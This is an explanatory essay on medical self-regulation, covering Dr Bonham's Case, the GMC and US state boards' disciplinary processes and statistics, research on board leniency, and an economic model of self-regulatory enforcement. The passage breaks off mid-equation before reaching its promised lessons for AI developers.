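# Medical self-regulation, the outside checks that keep it honest, and what AI developers can learn from it

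## What medical self-regulation is and why states granted it

In medical self-regulation, doctors set the standards for doctors and judge breaches of them, usually with powers granted by the state. In the United States, most of this work is done by state medical boards, which license doctors and can restrict or remove their licences. In the United Kingdom, the General Medical Council (GMC) does most of it. The American boards are public bodies, but most of their members are doctors (White, 2014, *Professional Self-Regulation in Medicine*). The usual complaint is that the people giving judgment have a stake in the outcome, and an English court upheld a version of that complaint in 1610.

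### Dr Bonham's Case

Thomas Bonham held a Cambridge doctorate in medicine and practised in London, where the College of Physicians decided who could practise. Henry VIII had founded the College by a charter of 1518. The charter, translated in the Royal College of Physicians' *The Charter of Incorporation*, barred anyone from practising physic in London or within seven miles of it without the College's sealed permission. Anyone who broke this rule owed £5 for each month of practice, half to the king and half to the College. The charter also required the College to elect four men every year, the censors, to oversee all physicians in the area and punish bad practice with fines and imprisonment.

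The Centre for Metropolitan History's *BONHAM, Thomas* (2004) summarises the College's side of the quarrel. In April 1606 the College examined Bonham, thought his answers poor, fined him £5 and told him to stop practising, but he carried on. That autumn he ignored a summons, and the censors raised the fine to £10 and ordered his arrest. In November he came with a lawyer, put his hat on, and declared that he would practise on the authority of his university whatever the College thought. The College sent him to prison. The Court of Common Pleas freed him about a week later, and he sued for false imprisonment.

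The dispute lasted more than three years. By October 1609 Bonham had been in prison again for some months, and the Archbishop of Canterbury wrote to the College on his behalf. The College sent a deputation to give its own account of Bonham's offences, and the Archbishop then agreed that Bonham should submit and give up his lawsuits. Bonham did not give them up, and by March 1610 he had won.

Sir Edward Coke, the Chief Justice of the Common Pleas, gave judgment for Bonham, though some of his colleagues had argued for the College. The standard account of the case is Coke's own, in *Part Eight of the Reports*. He relied mainly on a close reading of the charter, which allowed the College to jail people for bad practice. The College had jailed Bonham for practising without permission, for which the charter set a fixed penalty that the College had to recover at law. Coke thought this distinction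 sensible because bad treatment injures the patient's body, which makes it reasonable to punish the offender's body, while a man who treats patients well without a licence has injured nobody.

The most relevant of Coke's supporting reasons was that the censors could not be "Judges, Ministers, and parties" in the same case. They gave the sentence, issued the summons, and stood to collect half of the forfeiture. The financial conflict was worse than that. The College's half share applied only to the fixed monthly penalty. On Coke's reading, fines that the censors set at their own discretion, like Bonham's £5 and £10, belonged to the king, but the College had ordered Bonham to pay at its own next meeting.

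Lawyers mostly remember the case for a passage on whether courts can hold an act of Parliament void. *Bonham's Case 8 Coke 113b (1610)* explains that most of Coke's grounds were technical and that the case became famous later, when others used it as a precedent for judicial review. The advice to the College at the end is more useful for understanding self-regulation. Coke held that a prisoner of the College could contest the grounds for his imprisonment in court, because he "hath no other remedy" and the College might otherwise hold him forever without just cause. The College kept its monopoly and its power to punish bad doctors, but its decision to jail someone was no longer final. Its members were upset by this and, according to the Centre for Metropolitan History, hoped "that God acts lest medicine perishes and quacks triumph".

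### The bargain and the objection to it

Henry VIII's charter justified such powers by describing greedy and unskilled practitioners who preyed on a "rude and credulous populace" that could not protect itself. But this reason came from people with a stake in the outcome. Six physicians, three of them the king's own, had asked for the College, and the Royal College of Physicians' *History* credits them with persuading him.

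The economist Kenneth Arrow put the argument in its modern form in 1963, in "Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care". Someone who buys a bad loaf of bread finds out by eating it and can try another baker. A patient with a serious illness gets few chances to learn this way, because most people do not have the same serious illness many times. Outcomes are also a poor guide, since some patients recover after bad treatment and others die after good treatment. The doctor also knows far more than the patient about what the treatment can do. So patients often cannot judge the quality of care even after they have received it. White adds that patients who cannot evaluate a doctor may hesitate to trust any doctor, so all honest doctors gain from rules against false credentials and unfounded claims of a cure.

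The argument so far supports regulating medicine, but not necessarily having doctors do it. Weiss and Richman, in *Professional Self-Regulation in Medicine*, describe the case for self-regulation as a kind of social contract. If lay people cannot judge medical work, neither can the officials they elect, so only doctors can regulate it. The state therefore lends the profession a monopoly over the work and the authority to define good practice and discipline those who fall short. In return, the profession promises to put patients first and to police its own members.

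The sociologist Eliot Freidson studied this bargain for much of his career. As White reports, he came to describe professionalism as a "third logic" for organising work, an alternative to competitive markets and bureaucracies. But he had earlier made the best-known objection to the bargain. In *Profession of Medicine* (1970), he broke the profession's case for autonomy into three claims: that outsiders are not equipped to evaluate medical work, that doctors can be trusted to work conscientiously without supervision, and that the profession will deal with the rare doctor who does not. If the first claim is true, outsiders cannot check the other two, so only the profession is in a position to report on whether it has kept its promise.

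Weiss and Richman give a reasonable defense of part of self-regulation. They point out that medical errors are complicated, that colleagues who know the setting are best placed to understand them, and that doctors may speak more frankly about mistakes to other doctors in confidence. This is a good argument for having doctors decide whether a surgeon chose the right operation, but a much weaker one for having them decide questions an ordinary jury could handle, such as whether a doctor lied about his training or turned up drunk, or whether a regulator left a complaint unopened for two years. Coke's court did not need to assess Bonham's medical skill to see that the College had no power to jail him.

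Doctors with the power to judge colleagues can also be too harsh towards competitors, as well as too lenient towards members, which is the more familiar problem. Bonham, for instance, was competing for patients with the men who examined him. Critics whom White cites argue that the profession can restrict entry to keep doctors' incomes up. Weiss and Richman give an American example from the 1980s, in which Timothy Patrick brought an antitrust suit against William Burget and the Astoria Clinic over the use of peer review to drive out a rival. The suit cost the defendants $2.2 million.

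### Forms of regulation

People use "regulation" for several different arrangements, and they differ in what the rules forbid and in who applies them.

Licensing forbids anyone without permission to do the work itself. An American doctor, for example, needs a licence from the state in which she practises. Certification restricts only the use of a title. American specialty boards are the main medical example. Any licensed doctor may legally offer any specialist service, provided that he does not claim to be board certified. The difference is smaller in practice, because hospitals and insurers regularly use certification to decide which doctors they will admit and pay. Although certification is nominally voluntary, 90 percent of American physicians reported some form of board certification in a 2008 survey that White cites.

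In self-regulation, members of the occupation apply the rules. Peer review in American hospitals is a fairly pure example. A committee of doctors reviews cases in which a patient was harmed, compares the responsible doctor's actions with usual practice, and may recommend that the hospital withdraw that doctor's right to work there. Under supervised self-regulation, the profession's own regulator does the daily work and an outside public body checks the results. The GMC now works this way, overseen by the Professional Standards Authority (PSA). Under direct state regulation, officials make the decisions without the profession. For example, the US Drug Enforcement Administration, a federal agency, decides which doctors may prescribe controlled drugs such as opioids.

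A licence can come from any of these bodies, so we can't tell from state licensing alone who is really in charge. American medical boards, for example, are legally arms of the state, but most of their members are doctors. They also take their entry standards largely from the professional bodies that accredit medical schools, and their rules of conduct largely from professional codes of ethics.

### From keeping outsiders out to disciplining insiders

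The UK Parliament's *Medical Act 1858* gave Britain a national register of doctors. Its stated purpose was to let people who needed medical help "distinguish qualified from unqualified Practitioners", the same problem Arrow described a century later. In the terms above, the system was closer to certification than to licensing, because unregistered healers could still treat willing patients. But they could not sue for their fees, sign a valid medical certificate or hold most public medical posts, and they faced a penalty of up to £20 if they falsely claimed a medical title.

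Parliament gave the register to a council, now called the GMC. Medical colleges, apothecaries' bodies and universities chose 17 of its members, the Crown nominated six more, and the council elected a president. The council could strike off any doctor who had a criminal conviction or whom it judged guilty of "infamous Conduct in any professional Respect", a phrase Parliament left it to interpret. The state kept some control over training. If the council thought a college's examinations were too weak, it could only report this to the Privy Council, the Crown's formal advisers, who could then stop that college's qualifications from counting towards registration. Doctors who were struck off had much less protection. According to the Health Foundation, they gained a right of appeal only with the Medical Act 1950, 92 years after the council gained the power to strike them off.

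American states went further than Britain and banned unlicensed practice outright. Most of the older guild-style rules had disappeared in the era of President Andrew Jackson, and modern licensing laws arrived only towards the end of the nineteenth century. West Virginia's law of 1882 made it a crime to practise medicine without a certificate from the State Board of Health. The official report of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889) lists three ways to get one: a diploma from a reputable medical college, ten years of continuous practice in the state before March 1881, or an examination. Dent had practised for about half the required time. According to the statement of facts on vLex, he had a diploma from the American Medical Eclectic College of Cincinnati. The Eclectics were a rival school of medicine that favoured plant remedies, and the board would not accept the diploma.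 A jury found him guilty and the trial court fined him $50, according to the text on FindLaw.

Dent argued that he had a vested right in a practice he had already built. The Supreme Court ruled against him. Justice Stephen Field reasoned, again much as Arrow later would, that few patients can assess a doctor's learning for themselves, so they have to rely on a licence from an authority "competent to judge". The ruling put state medical licensing on a firm constitutional footing, but it is less clear whether it did patients much good at the time. The historian James Mohr calls it a "policy wager" (cited in Johnson 2019, *Finding Historical Context in Medical Regulation*). The Court backed the profession's demand for scientific training, giving it legal protection first in the expectation that better treatment would follow once medical science had improved.

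For the next seventy years, American boards put most of their effort into examining and licensing newcomers. When they did discipline people, they often targeted unlicensed healers or members of other health occupations doing work that doctors regarded as their own. This account comes from *The History of the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2012), adapted from a book on the Federation, the boards' national association. Johnson, who works for the Federation, wrote that book with its chief executive, so the account is unlikely to be biased against the boards.

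The shift began with a 1961 report by a committee of the American Medical Association (AMA), the main professional body for American doctors. The committee found that relatively few boards penalised unfit doctors. Some boards had no money to do so, only a minority seemed to have formal rules for investigations and hearings, and doctors were reluctant to report or testify against each other. Still, the committee thought the great majority of boards had adequate means to act, and that their own reluctance was the larger obstacle. One board had no budget for investigations and insisted it didn't need one. Of the 15 board members the committee interviewed, 13 believed their board was handling discipline adequately.

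The Federation's survey in 1959 and 1960 gave a similar picture. Eleven of the 41 boards that replied had no legal authority to revoke a licence, yet 29 of the 41 were satisfied with their state's law. Harold Jervey, the Federation's president, guessed in 1961 that between one and three percent of practising doctors, or 2,500 to 7,000 people, deserved punishment for serious offences, though nobody had the records to check this. These criticisms came from organised medicine itself, so they are hard to dismiss as the views of outsiders who did not understand the work. They also support Freidson's worry, because the boards had been judging their own performance and had found it acceptable.

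Change was slow. In 1962 the AMA gave the Federation $10,000 to set up the first central record of disciplinary actions by state boards. During the 1960s states also began to appoint public members, who came from outside the profession, to the boards. Over the following decades disciplining licensed doctors became a main part of a board's work, though critics still think boards are too lenient.

Bonham got his remedy from a court, which did not need the College's permission to hear him. Modern medicine has four such outside checks. The first is informed consent, which patients can give or withhold. A doctor generally needs their agreement before treating them and has to explain the material risks and reasonable alternatives first. The second is malpractice liability, which judges and juries can impose only when an injured patient sues. The third is the power of legislatures and governments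 to amend or withdraw the charter, meaning any royal or statutory grant under which the profession governs itself. The fourth is outside appeal, which lets courts and oversight regulators review what the profession's own regulator decided or failed to decide.

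## How medical boards discipline doctors, and how often

All four outside checks act on a profession that also disciplines itself. Suppose a surgeon nicks a patient's bowel during a routine operation, dismisses her fever for three days, and then rewrites the notes to show examinations he never did. She survives and complains. Her complaint raises a clinical question, whether a competent surgeon would have caught the injury sooner, and a question about the surgeon's honesty. American and British regulators would take her complaint through similar stages, but different kinds of people would decide it in each country.

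### A complaint to an American board

Procedures vary between states, but the process usually starts when someone sends a complaint form to the state medical board. To decide whether to investigate, board staff check that the board licenses the doctor and that the alleged conduct, if it happened, would break the state's medical practice act, the statute that says who may practise and what counts as misconduct. No proof is required at this stage. Many complaints go no further because they concern a bill, a long wait or a rude receptionist.

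If there is, an investigator collects the records, interviews the patient and asks the surgeon for his side. The board asks another doctor, usually from the same specialty, whether the care fell below the accepted standard. If the reviewer thinks many good surgeons would have missed the injury, the board will probably drop the clinical part of the complaint. The allegation of false notes may be easier to prove, since an electronic record normally logs who changed an entry and when.

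Board members or the board's lawyers then decide whether to close the case, send the surgeon a private warning, or charge him. After a charge, the two sides usually negotiate. In a settlement, often called a consent order, the surgeon accepts a sanction without a hearing, which saves the board money but leaves the evidence untested. If they can't agree, an administrative law judge or a panel of board members hears the case. Most states require proof by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning the charge is more likely true than not. Some require clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard that Washington's Supreme Court imposed on the state's medical discipline in 2001.

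Even where a judge hears the witnesses, the board normally decides the case. *Doctors Playing Lawyers* (Allensworth and Gallagher, 2024) points out that this is unusual in the United States, where judges and juries decide nearly every other kind of legal case. The board can reprimand the surgeon, put him on probation with conditions, or suspend or revoke his licence. He can then challenge the decision in court.

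The board also has to tell the public about charges, and this step can fail even when the earlier ones work. Washington law requires the medical board to notify the media when an investigation leads to formal charges. *Washington Law Says to Alert the Public When Doctors Are Accused of Misconduct* (Hiruko, 2026) found that the board often waited months to do it. The board announced the charges against 12 doctors only after their cases had ended, and all 12 kept their licences in the meantime. The board took six weeks to announce charges against another doctor, who faced repeated accusations of sexual misconduct. He kept seeing patients during those weeks, and one of them alleges that he abused her.

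### The same complaint at the GMC

In the UK, the patient would write to the GMC. The GMC's *Concerns about fitness to practise* (2026) describes the stages, and the table also gives the number of decisions at each stage in 2025.

| Stage | Who decides | Test | Decisions in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | GMC staff | Does the complaint suggest a problem serious enough to investigate? | 13,465 assessed, 12,146 closed |
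| End of investigation | Two case examiners, one a doctor and one a lay person | Is there a realistic prospect that a tribunal would find the case proved? | 679 decided, 184 sent to a tribunal |
| Hearing | A tribunal separate from the GMC's investigators | Are the facts more likely true than not, and do they impair the doctor's fitness to practise? | 160 hearings, 124 findings of impairment |
| Sanction | The same tribunal | What do patient safety and public confidence require? | 48 struck off, 68 suspended, 7 given conditions |

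The GMC does not tell the surgeon or his employer about the complaint during triage. If the information is unclear, staff can make a limited "provisional enquiry" before deciding whether to investigate fully, and they inform both when they do. The GMC opened 997 full investigations in 2025. In a full investigation, it gathers medical records, witness statements and expert reports. If the surgeon looks dangerous, it can ask a separate tribunal to restrict his work while it investigates.

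The surgeon then receives the detailed allegations and the evidence for them. Mondaq's *An Overview Of The GMC Fitness To Practise Process For Doctors* calls this the last chance to settle a case without a hearing, which will probably be public. The two case examiners read his reply and apply the realistic prospect test, which requires a genuine rather than remote chance of proving both the facts and the impairment. According to the GMC, case examiners closed 309 cases with no further action in 2025, gave 110 doctors warnings, agreed restrictions with 60 and gave advice to 16. The rest went to a tribunal.

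The Medical Practitioners Tribunal Service runs the hearings and operates separately from the GMC's investigations. A panel normally has three members, including at least one doctor and one lay person. The panel first decides the facts, which the GMC must prove on the balance of probabilities, meaning they are more likely than not to be true. It then uses its judgment to decide whether those facts make the surgeon unfit to practise. Last year, panels found that 34 doctors' fitness to practise was not impaired, but gave 11 of them warnings.

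About 90 percent of complaints go no further than triage. The odds of reaching later stages are harder to calculate, because the GMC counts decisions made in 2025 and many of those cases began earlier. Dividing complaints by tribunal referrals gives a rough estimate of one referral for every 73 complaints.

The closure rate could reflect leniency or sensible filtering. The Medical Protection Society's *Commenting on the GMC's 2025 Fitness to Practise statistics report* (2026) takes the second view, and objects that the regulator has to spend time on so many complaints that fall far below the threshold. The Society defends doctors, so we would expect it to take this view. But complaints rose by 25 percent in one year for reasons the GMC does not fully understand, so it is quite possible that many of the new ones belonged elsewhere. Someone would have to reread the closed files to find out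 whether staff closed the right complaints.

Cases still took almost two years on average in 2024/25, according to Healthcare Management's *'Deep concerns' over fitness to practise case delays*. The Professional Standards Authority judged that the GMC had met all five standards for handling such cases, though it noted a rise in older cases that were still open.

Our surgeon's lie would probably matter more than the operation. GMC decision makers consider how serious the concern is, its context, and how the doctor has responded, according to Clinical Services Journal's *New GMC guidance on handling of fitness to practise concerns*. A surgeon who admitted an honest mistake and retrained would have responded well, but showing that you have remedied dishonesty is much harder. More than 90 percent of the cases that reached tribunals in 2025 involved misconduct (such as dishonesty or sexual misconduct),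 criminal convictions, or both.

### Colleagues who keep quiet

Who makes the complaint also seems to matter. The GMC analysed ten years of its own cases and found that outcomes were most closely associated with criminal convictions, the type and severity of the allegation, and the source of the referral (reported in Fitness to Practise News, *GMC research finds case characteristics, not protected characteristics, most closely linked to ...*, 2026). It found no reliable independent link with protected characteristics, such as a doctor's race or sex.

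Colleagues and employers know the most about a doctor's work, but they make few of the complaints. Mondaq reports 10,717 complaints from members of the public in 2025 and 190 from doctors' employers. Some of this gap is intentional, since the GMC encourages employers to deal with less serious problems themselves and sends advisers to explain which problems meet its threshold. But surveys of American doctors suggest that it is also common for doctors to say nothing about a colleague's problems.

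Campbell and colleagues (2007), in *Professionalism in Medicine*, surveyed 1,662 American doctors about professional norms and their own conduct. Ninety-six percent agreed that doctors should report impaired or incompetent colleagues, but 45 percent of those who had come across such a colleague had failed to report one. A 2010 survey of 1,891 doctors by DesRoches and colleagues found that 17 percent had direct knowledge of an incompetent colleague in their own hospital or practice, and about a third of these had not reported the person. Doctors most often did nothing because they believed someone else was dealing with the problem, believed nothing would come of a report, or feared retribution.

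These are doctors' own accounts of their behaviour, so they probably understate how often doctors stay silent about colleagues. A doctor who tells the head of department has still done something useful, even if no regulator hears of it. The findings count most against the argument that doctors should regulate doctors because they understand the work best. Even an expert licensing board gains little from what a surgeon's colleagues know if they don't pass it on.

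Since September 1990, US hospitals and licensing boards have had to report certain disciplinary actions to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database, and malpractice insurers have had to report every payment made on a doctor's behalf. Hospitals must check the Data Bank when they appoint a doctor and at least every two years afterwards. Boards may check it but don't have to, and patients cannot look up a doctor at all. Oshel and Steinbrook (2024) describe these rules in *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards' Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*. Oshel is a former associate director of the Data Bank.

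Hospital reports are known to miss some doctors, because a hospital that formally disciplines a doctor may have to report it, and so has a reason to ask him to leave quietly instead. Allensworth and Gallagher give the example of Christopher Duntsch, a neurosurgeon who maimed or killed dozens of spinal patients in fourteen months. Three Dallas hospitals learned what he was doing and asked him to leave.

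### How much American boards differ

The UK has one regulator for all its doctors. The US has 64 boards, because some states have a separate one for osteopathic physicians, who train in their own schools but do the same work. Public Citizen, a consumer organisation, ranks the boards by how often they take serious action, and published its latest ranking, for 2023 to 2025, in November 2026. *Georgia medical board among weakest in nation* (Teegardin, 2026) reports that Alaska, Ohio and Alabama had the highest rates, and that Georgia came second from last, ahead of Indiana.

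In this ranking, a serious action is one that clearly affects a doctor's ability to practise, such as a revocation, a suspension or the surrender of a licence during an investigation. In the previous edition, Oshel and Steinbrook left out probation because boards can't enforce most of its conditions. For example, an order that a chaperone attend every pelvic examination depends largely on the doctor obeying it.

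Georgia's board averaged 13.3 serious actions a year and licenses about 55,000 doctors, or about 0.24 actions per 1,000. It would need 500 percent more actions to match Alaska, so Alaska's rate must be around 1.5. The previous edition, for 2021 to 2023, had an even wider range. Ohio led with 1.82 serious actions per 1,000 doctors a year, California's main board took 0.73, and Indiana came last with 0.17. The national average fell from 0.92 in 2019–2021 to 0.81, as actions dropped and the number of doctors grew.

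There are several reasons to be careful about treating a high disciplinary rate as a sign of good regulation, though boards that do well in these rankings welcome them. When Wisconsin came eighth for 2019–2021, with a rate of 1.23, its regulators issued a press release headed *Wisconsin receives top 10 ranking for protecting patients* (2023).

Some boards take so few serious actions that a couple of extra cases can move them a long way up or down a ranking. Alaska's board took five in 2021, two in 2022 and eight in 2023. Averaging over three years helps, and Oshel and Steinbrook also excluded boards with fewer than 5,000 doctors from their 2021–2023 ranking, but neither step removes the problem.

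The counts also depend on what boards report. Pennsylvania's main board, which oversees almost 56,000 doctors, took 84 serious actions in 2017, 30 in 2021, 13 in 2022 and none in 2023. The board may have stopped disciplining doctors, but it seems at least as likely that the way it classified or reported its decisions changed. A ranking based on those reports will be the same in either case.

Oshel and Steinbrook see no reason to think that doctors are worse in one state than in another, so they assume quality is equal and attribute all the differences in discipline rates to the boards. This is plausible for the elevenfold gap between Ohio and neighbouring Indiana, but much less convincing for the gap between a state with a rate of 0.8 and one with a rate of 1.0. States also differ in how many of their licensed doctors work there and in how easily patients and hospitals can complain.

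The largest problem is that nobody knows the right rate. A board could raise its rate by suspending doctors for trivial offences, and a board that caught problems early might need to suspend few. Oshel and Steinbrook accept that no objective standard exists. Kentucky had the highest rate in their 2017–2019 figures, 2.29, and they say there is no evidence that even this was enough to protect patients.

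The GMC shows how misleading the rate can be. In 2025, 183 doctors either agreed restrictions with case examiners or were struck off, suspended or restricted by a tribunal. That is about 0.45 per 1,000 registered doctors, little more than half the American average for 2021–2023. The comparison is rough, since Public Citizen also counts actions such as emergency suspensions, but the GMC would still sit in the lower part of the American table. Yet Allensworth and Gallagher think British discipline is the tougher of the two.

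A very low rate that lasts for years is still informative. Public Citizen says Georgia has ranked 50th out of 51 in its three-year averages going back to 2019, although a list from The Hospitalist for 2019–2021 puts it third from the bottom, above Nevada and New Hampshire. Georgia's board takes 13 serious actions a year, while a board with the same 55,000 doctors would take about 45 at the 2021–2023 national average. Counting errors are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

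### Georgia

The Georgia Composite Medical Board has 13 physicians and two public members, all appointed by the governor. Its staff investigate complaints and prepare the files, and the members decide what discipline to impose.

In June 2026, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported many cases in which malpractice had killed or permanently injured a patient and the doctor had no public disciplinary record. It also reported on a dermatologist in Georgia who operated on a 13-year-old boy with enlarged breast tissue, a condition that usually goes away by itself, and left him disfigured. Georgia's board found nothing that called for public discipline. The board in North Carolina, where the doctor also held a licence, concluded that he should never have performed the operation on a patient of that age, and he then made his licence there inactive.

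The board says it doesn't have enough staff. "Our current legal, compliance and investigative staffing have not kept pace," its executive director, Jason Jones, told Teegardin, adding that this had contributed to a backlog. The board plans to ask the legislature for 25 new positions. State auditors warned in 2020 that the board lacked the staff and money to do its job, and recommended that it keep all the licence fees Georgia's doctors pay it, most of which go into the state's general fund. The governor and legislature have largely ignored calls for a big increase in funding. Oshel, a critic of the board, agrees that a shortage of money probably explains much of its rank.

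But a shortage of staff explains delay better than it explains leniency. We would expect a board with too few investigators to have many unfinished cases, as Georgia's does, but not necessarily to impose light sanctions in the cases it finishes. Yet an earlier investigation by the Atlanta newspaper, which Allensworth and Gallagher cite, found that two thirds of the doctors whom Georgia's board had disciplined for sexual misconduct could go on practising. More staff might have produced stronger evidence, but the board had already found against these doctors, and its members chose the sanctions. The investigation dates from 2016, so today's members may choose differently.

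Patients can't easily make up for this by checking doctors themselves. A 2001 Georgia law gives them a right to information about their doctors, and the board's website is supposed to provide it. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Why you will have problems checking out your Georgia doctor* (2026) found that most of the site's information on malpractice insurance appeared to be wrong, that felony convictions were missing, and that the site did not reliably show whether the board had disciplined a doctor. The dermatologist's Georgia profile was clean, although Tennessee had also reprimanded him in a 2023 case.

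### Staff, independence and public members

Georgia's case suggests that more resources or tighter outside control might fix a weak board. *Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline* (Law and Hansen, 2009) tested both remedies nationwide.

Two theories of how regulators behave lead to different predictions about which medical boards will be stricter. On the first, regulators slack off unless politicians watch them. Boards should then be stricter when the state controls their budgets, when other government departments supervise them, and when more of their members come from outside medicine. On the second, some politicians take campaign money from organised medicine and would prefer a lenient board, while professionals with a reputation to protect may enforce the rules well if left alone. Independent boards should then be stricter. Both theories predict that boards with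 more staff will discipline more doctors.

Law and Hansen used records from the Federation of State Medical Boards for 65 boards in 1993, 1996, 1999 and 2003. For each board they had the number of disciplinary actions per 1,000 doctors, its size and staffing, and the share of members who were not physicians. They also knew whether the board received state money, whether the state taxed its revenue, and whether it could discipline doctors without consulting other parts of government. They called boards that could "independent". Semi-independent boards answered partly to another department, such as the department of health.

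Simply comparing strict boards with lenient ones would not work well, because Ohio and Indiana differ in many ways besides their boards. So Law and Hansen looked at what happened when the same board changed. Their main equation was

$y_{ist} = \alpha + R_{ist}\beta + X_{st}\gamma + T_t + B_i + \varepsilon_{ist}$

where $y$ is the rate of discipline by board $i$ in state $s$ and year $t$, $R$ contains the board's characteristics, and $X$ contains facts about the state such as income and the governor's party. $B_i$ absorbs everything about a board that stays the same over time, and $T_t$ absorbs changes that affect all boards in a given year. The coefficients $\beta$ therefore show whether boards became stricter after they gained staff, say, compared with boards that did not. The last term is random error.

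The average board took 7.05 actions per 1,000 doctors. This is far above Public Citizen's rates, mainly because it includes reprimands and other mild sanctions and gives tiny boards the same weight as large ones. The estimated effects on this overall rate were as follows.

| Change in the board | Change in actions per 1,000 doctors | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One more member per 1,000 doctors | +1.14 | 0.36 |
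| One more full-time employee per 1,000 doctors | +0.28 | 0.16 |
| From semi-independent to independent | +1.66 | 0.90 |
| From no outside members to all outside members | +4.96 | 5.56 |
| Starts to receive state funding | −0.06 | 1.40 |
| State starts to tax its revenue | −2.13 | 1.56 |

The result for resources is the most reliable. Larger boards disciplined more doctors, and so did boards with more staff, though that finding is less certain. Law and Hansen divided both discipline and staffing by the number of doctors, so an error in that number could create a false link between them, but they got similar results using simple counts of actions. These findings fit the Georgia board's account of itself. The estimate for taxing a board's revenue, which is close to what Georgia does, is also in the expected direction but is too imprecise to rely on.

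Independence from state government was associated with about 24 percent more discipline. This is evidence against the view that outside control makes boards stricter, but it isn't very strong. The estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level, and it comes entirely from the small number of boards that switched between independent and semi-independent. When Law and Hansen looked at types of sanction separately, they found the effect for restrictions on licences but no significant effect for their removal. The finding held when they allowed each board its own trend over time. They also found that a board's current structure did not predict its discipline in earlier years. If it had, that would have suggested that something else was driving both.

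Public members made no statistically significant difference to any kind of discipline, but the standard error is larger than the estimate, so the data can't show that public members are useless. For a board that raised its outside share by ten percentage points, the results are compatible with anything from slightly less discipline to about 1.6 more actions per 1,000 doctors, which would be a large increase. No board in the sample had an outside majority, and most had between 10 and 30 percent outside members, so the study can't show what would happen if outsiders controlled the votes. An older study by Dolan and Urban, which covered 1960 to 1977, found that boards with more non-physicians disciplined more doctors.

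Law and Hansen explain the difference by arguing that by the 1990s the profession had its own reasons to police its members, so extra supervision of the boards added little. Boards disciplined about 0.06 percent of doctors a year in the 1960s and still only 0.14 percent in 1981, but discipline increased eightfold between the early 1980s and the mid-1990s. By then, malpractice suits had become common, consumer groups and journalists had begun to criticise boards, and insurers had started to question doctors' decisions. This is Law and Hansen's interpretation, and their one statistical measure of pressure from insurers had no significant effect. If they are right, evidence against the value of political control of a board is not evidence against the value of outside pressure on the profession.

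### How board members reach decisions

Allensworth and Gallagher think the composition of medical boards matters a great deal. By their count, Rhode Island is the only state whose law creates a medical board without a majority of medical professionals. They give two reasons why boards with a professional majority are too lenient. The familiar one is that members see the doctor before them as a colleague with the same training, hopes and pressures. Their more original point is that board members don't know how to regulate. They are busy doctors who take a few days away from their practices to hear cases, and the law often gives them little more guidance than to protect the "health, safety and welfare" of the public. A jury in a minor criminal trial gets clearer instructions, including a list of what the prosecution has to prove.

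This weakens the usual defence of self-regulation, which is that expertise makes up for bias. A surgeon on the board can tell whether another surgeon waited too long to reopen a patient, but she has no special knowledge of whether a doctor who forged his notes will do it again, or of whether probation works. Allensworth and Gallagher note that lawyers, who also judge each other but understand rules and procedure, seem somewhat harsher on their own members than doctors are, though the two scholars think lawyers are still too lenient.

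For evidence, they read and coded five years of decisions by Tennessee's medical board, which they chose partly because it falls near the middle in the few available comparisons of state boards. In a high percentage of cases, the board let doctors stay in practice after egregious misconduct, including fraud, trading drugs for sex and selling forged prescriptions. They then coded two years of decisions by the British tribunals, which use more legal expertise, more detailed guidance and more people from outside medicine than Tennessee's board. The British panels were harsher on doctors who had committed major misconduct. British discipline can be tougher even though British regulators take relatively few serious actions per registered doctor, because the tribunals see few doctors but often remove or suspend those they see.

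The comparison can't show which of these differences matters. British doctors mostly work for a national health service, and the GMC sends only its most serious disputed cases to a tribunal, so the two sets of cases may not be alike. Allensworth and Gallagher acknowledge that doctors in such different systems are hard to compare. Their results are still compatible with Law and Hansen's. Adding two public members to a board of 13 doctors may well have no effect, while a separate tribunal with clear guidance and a different mix of people could have a large one.

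Rhode Island's medical board lacks a professional majority, but there is no sign that this has made it unusually strict. In Oshel and Steinbrook's figures, it took seven serious actions in 2021, one in 2022 and one in 2023. The state and the numbers are small, but they give a slight reason not to expect too much from a board's composition alone.

Boards could also change their own practices without waiting for legislators to change their membership. With advice from state boards, researchers have drawn up 56 policy recommendations for protecting patients from doctors who commit the worst wrongdoing. Most have had little uptake, according to *Learning from Leading Peers* (2025), which looked at seven boards that had recently adopted new patient protections.

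## Why a self-regulator goes easy on its members, and what an outside threat changes

Sympathy for colleagues is one explanation for lenient medical boards. Economists have another that doesn't depend on sympathy. If a regulator serves its members, and its members earn more when customers can't check up on them, then lax enforcement benefits them financially.

*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models how strictly a self-regulator polices its members when the government might step in. The paper focuses on finance, where the US government leaves part of the policing of brokers to self-regulatory organizations (SROs), industry-run bodies that make and enforce rules for their members. The New York Stock Exchange is one of its examples. Medicine differs from broking in important ways, but the model helps show when an outside threat should work and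 when it should fail.

### Why lax enforcement pays

A client gives an agent money to invest, and only the agent sees whether the investment does well or badly. If it does well, the agent can report that it did badly and keep the difference.

The client has two ways to keep the agent honest, which Van Koten and Ortmann (2014), in *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, call the whip and the carrot. The whip is a penalty for lying, which works only if someone investigates often enough. The carrot is a success fee, which the client pays when the agent reports a good result.

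The self-regulator decides what share of bad reports to investigate and how heavily to punish an agent who lied. The less it investigates, the more an agent gains by lying, and the larger the success fee clients have to offer to keep agents honest. Competition between agents can't remove this fee, because a client has no reason to believe an agent who promises to be honest for less. DeMarzo and colleagues conclude that control of enforcement gives "substantial market power" to agents who would otherwise have to compete.

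The self-regulator does not abandon enforcement altogether, because clients can still leave. Each client has some other use for the money, and those with the best alternatives leave first as fees rise. The self-regulator therefore balances the size of the fee against the number of clients, and ends up investigating less than clients would like. DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2000) also found, in an early version of the model (*The Enforcement Policy of a Self-Regulatory Organization*), that the self-regulator sets lower penalties than clients would choose and becomes stricter as clients' alternatives improve. Making investigations cheaper does not necessarily help, since the self-regulator might respond by investigating less.

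Van Koten and Ortmann put numbers on this. In their baseline example, an investment returns 200 with a probability of 25 percent and 20 otherwise, so a successful lie is worth 180. An agent caught lying loses everything. Agents dislike risk, and value a sum of money in proportion to its square root. If someone investigates a share $p$ of bad reports, an agent will be honest only when

$\sqrt{\text{fee}} \geq (1-p)\sqrt{180}$

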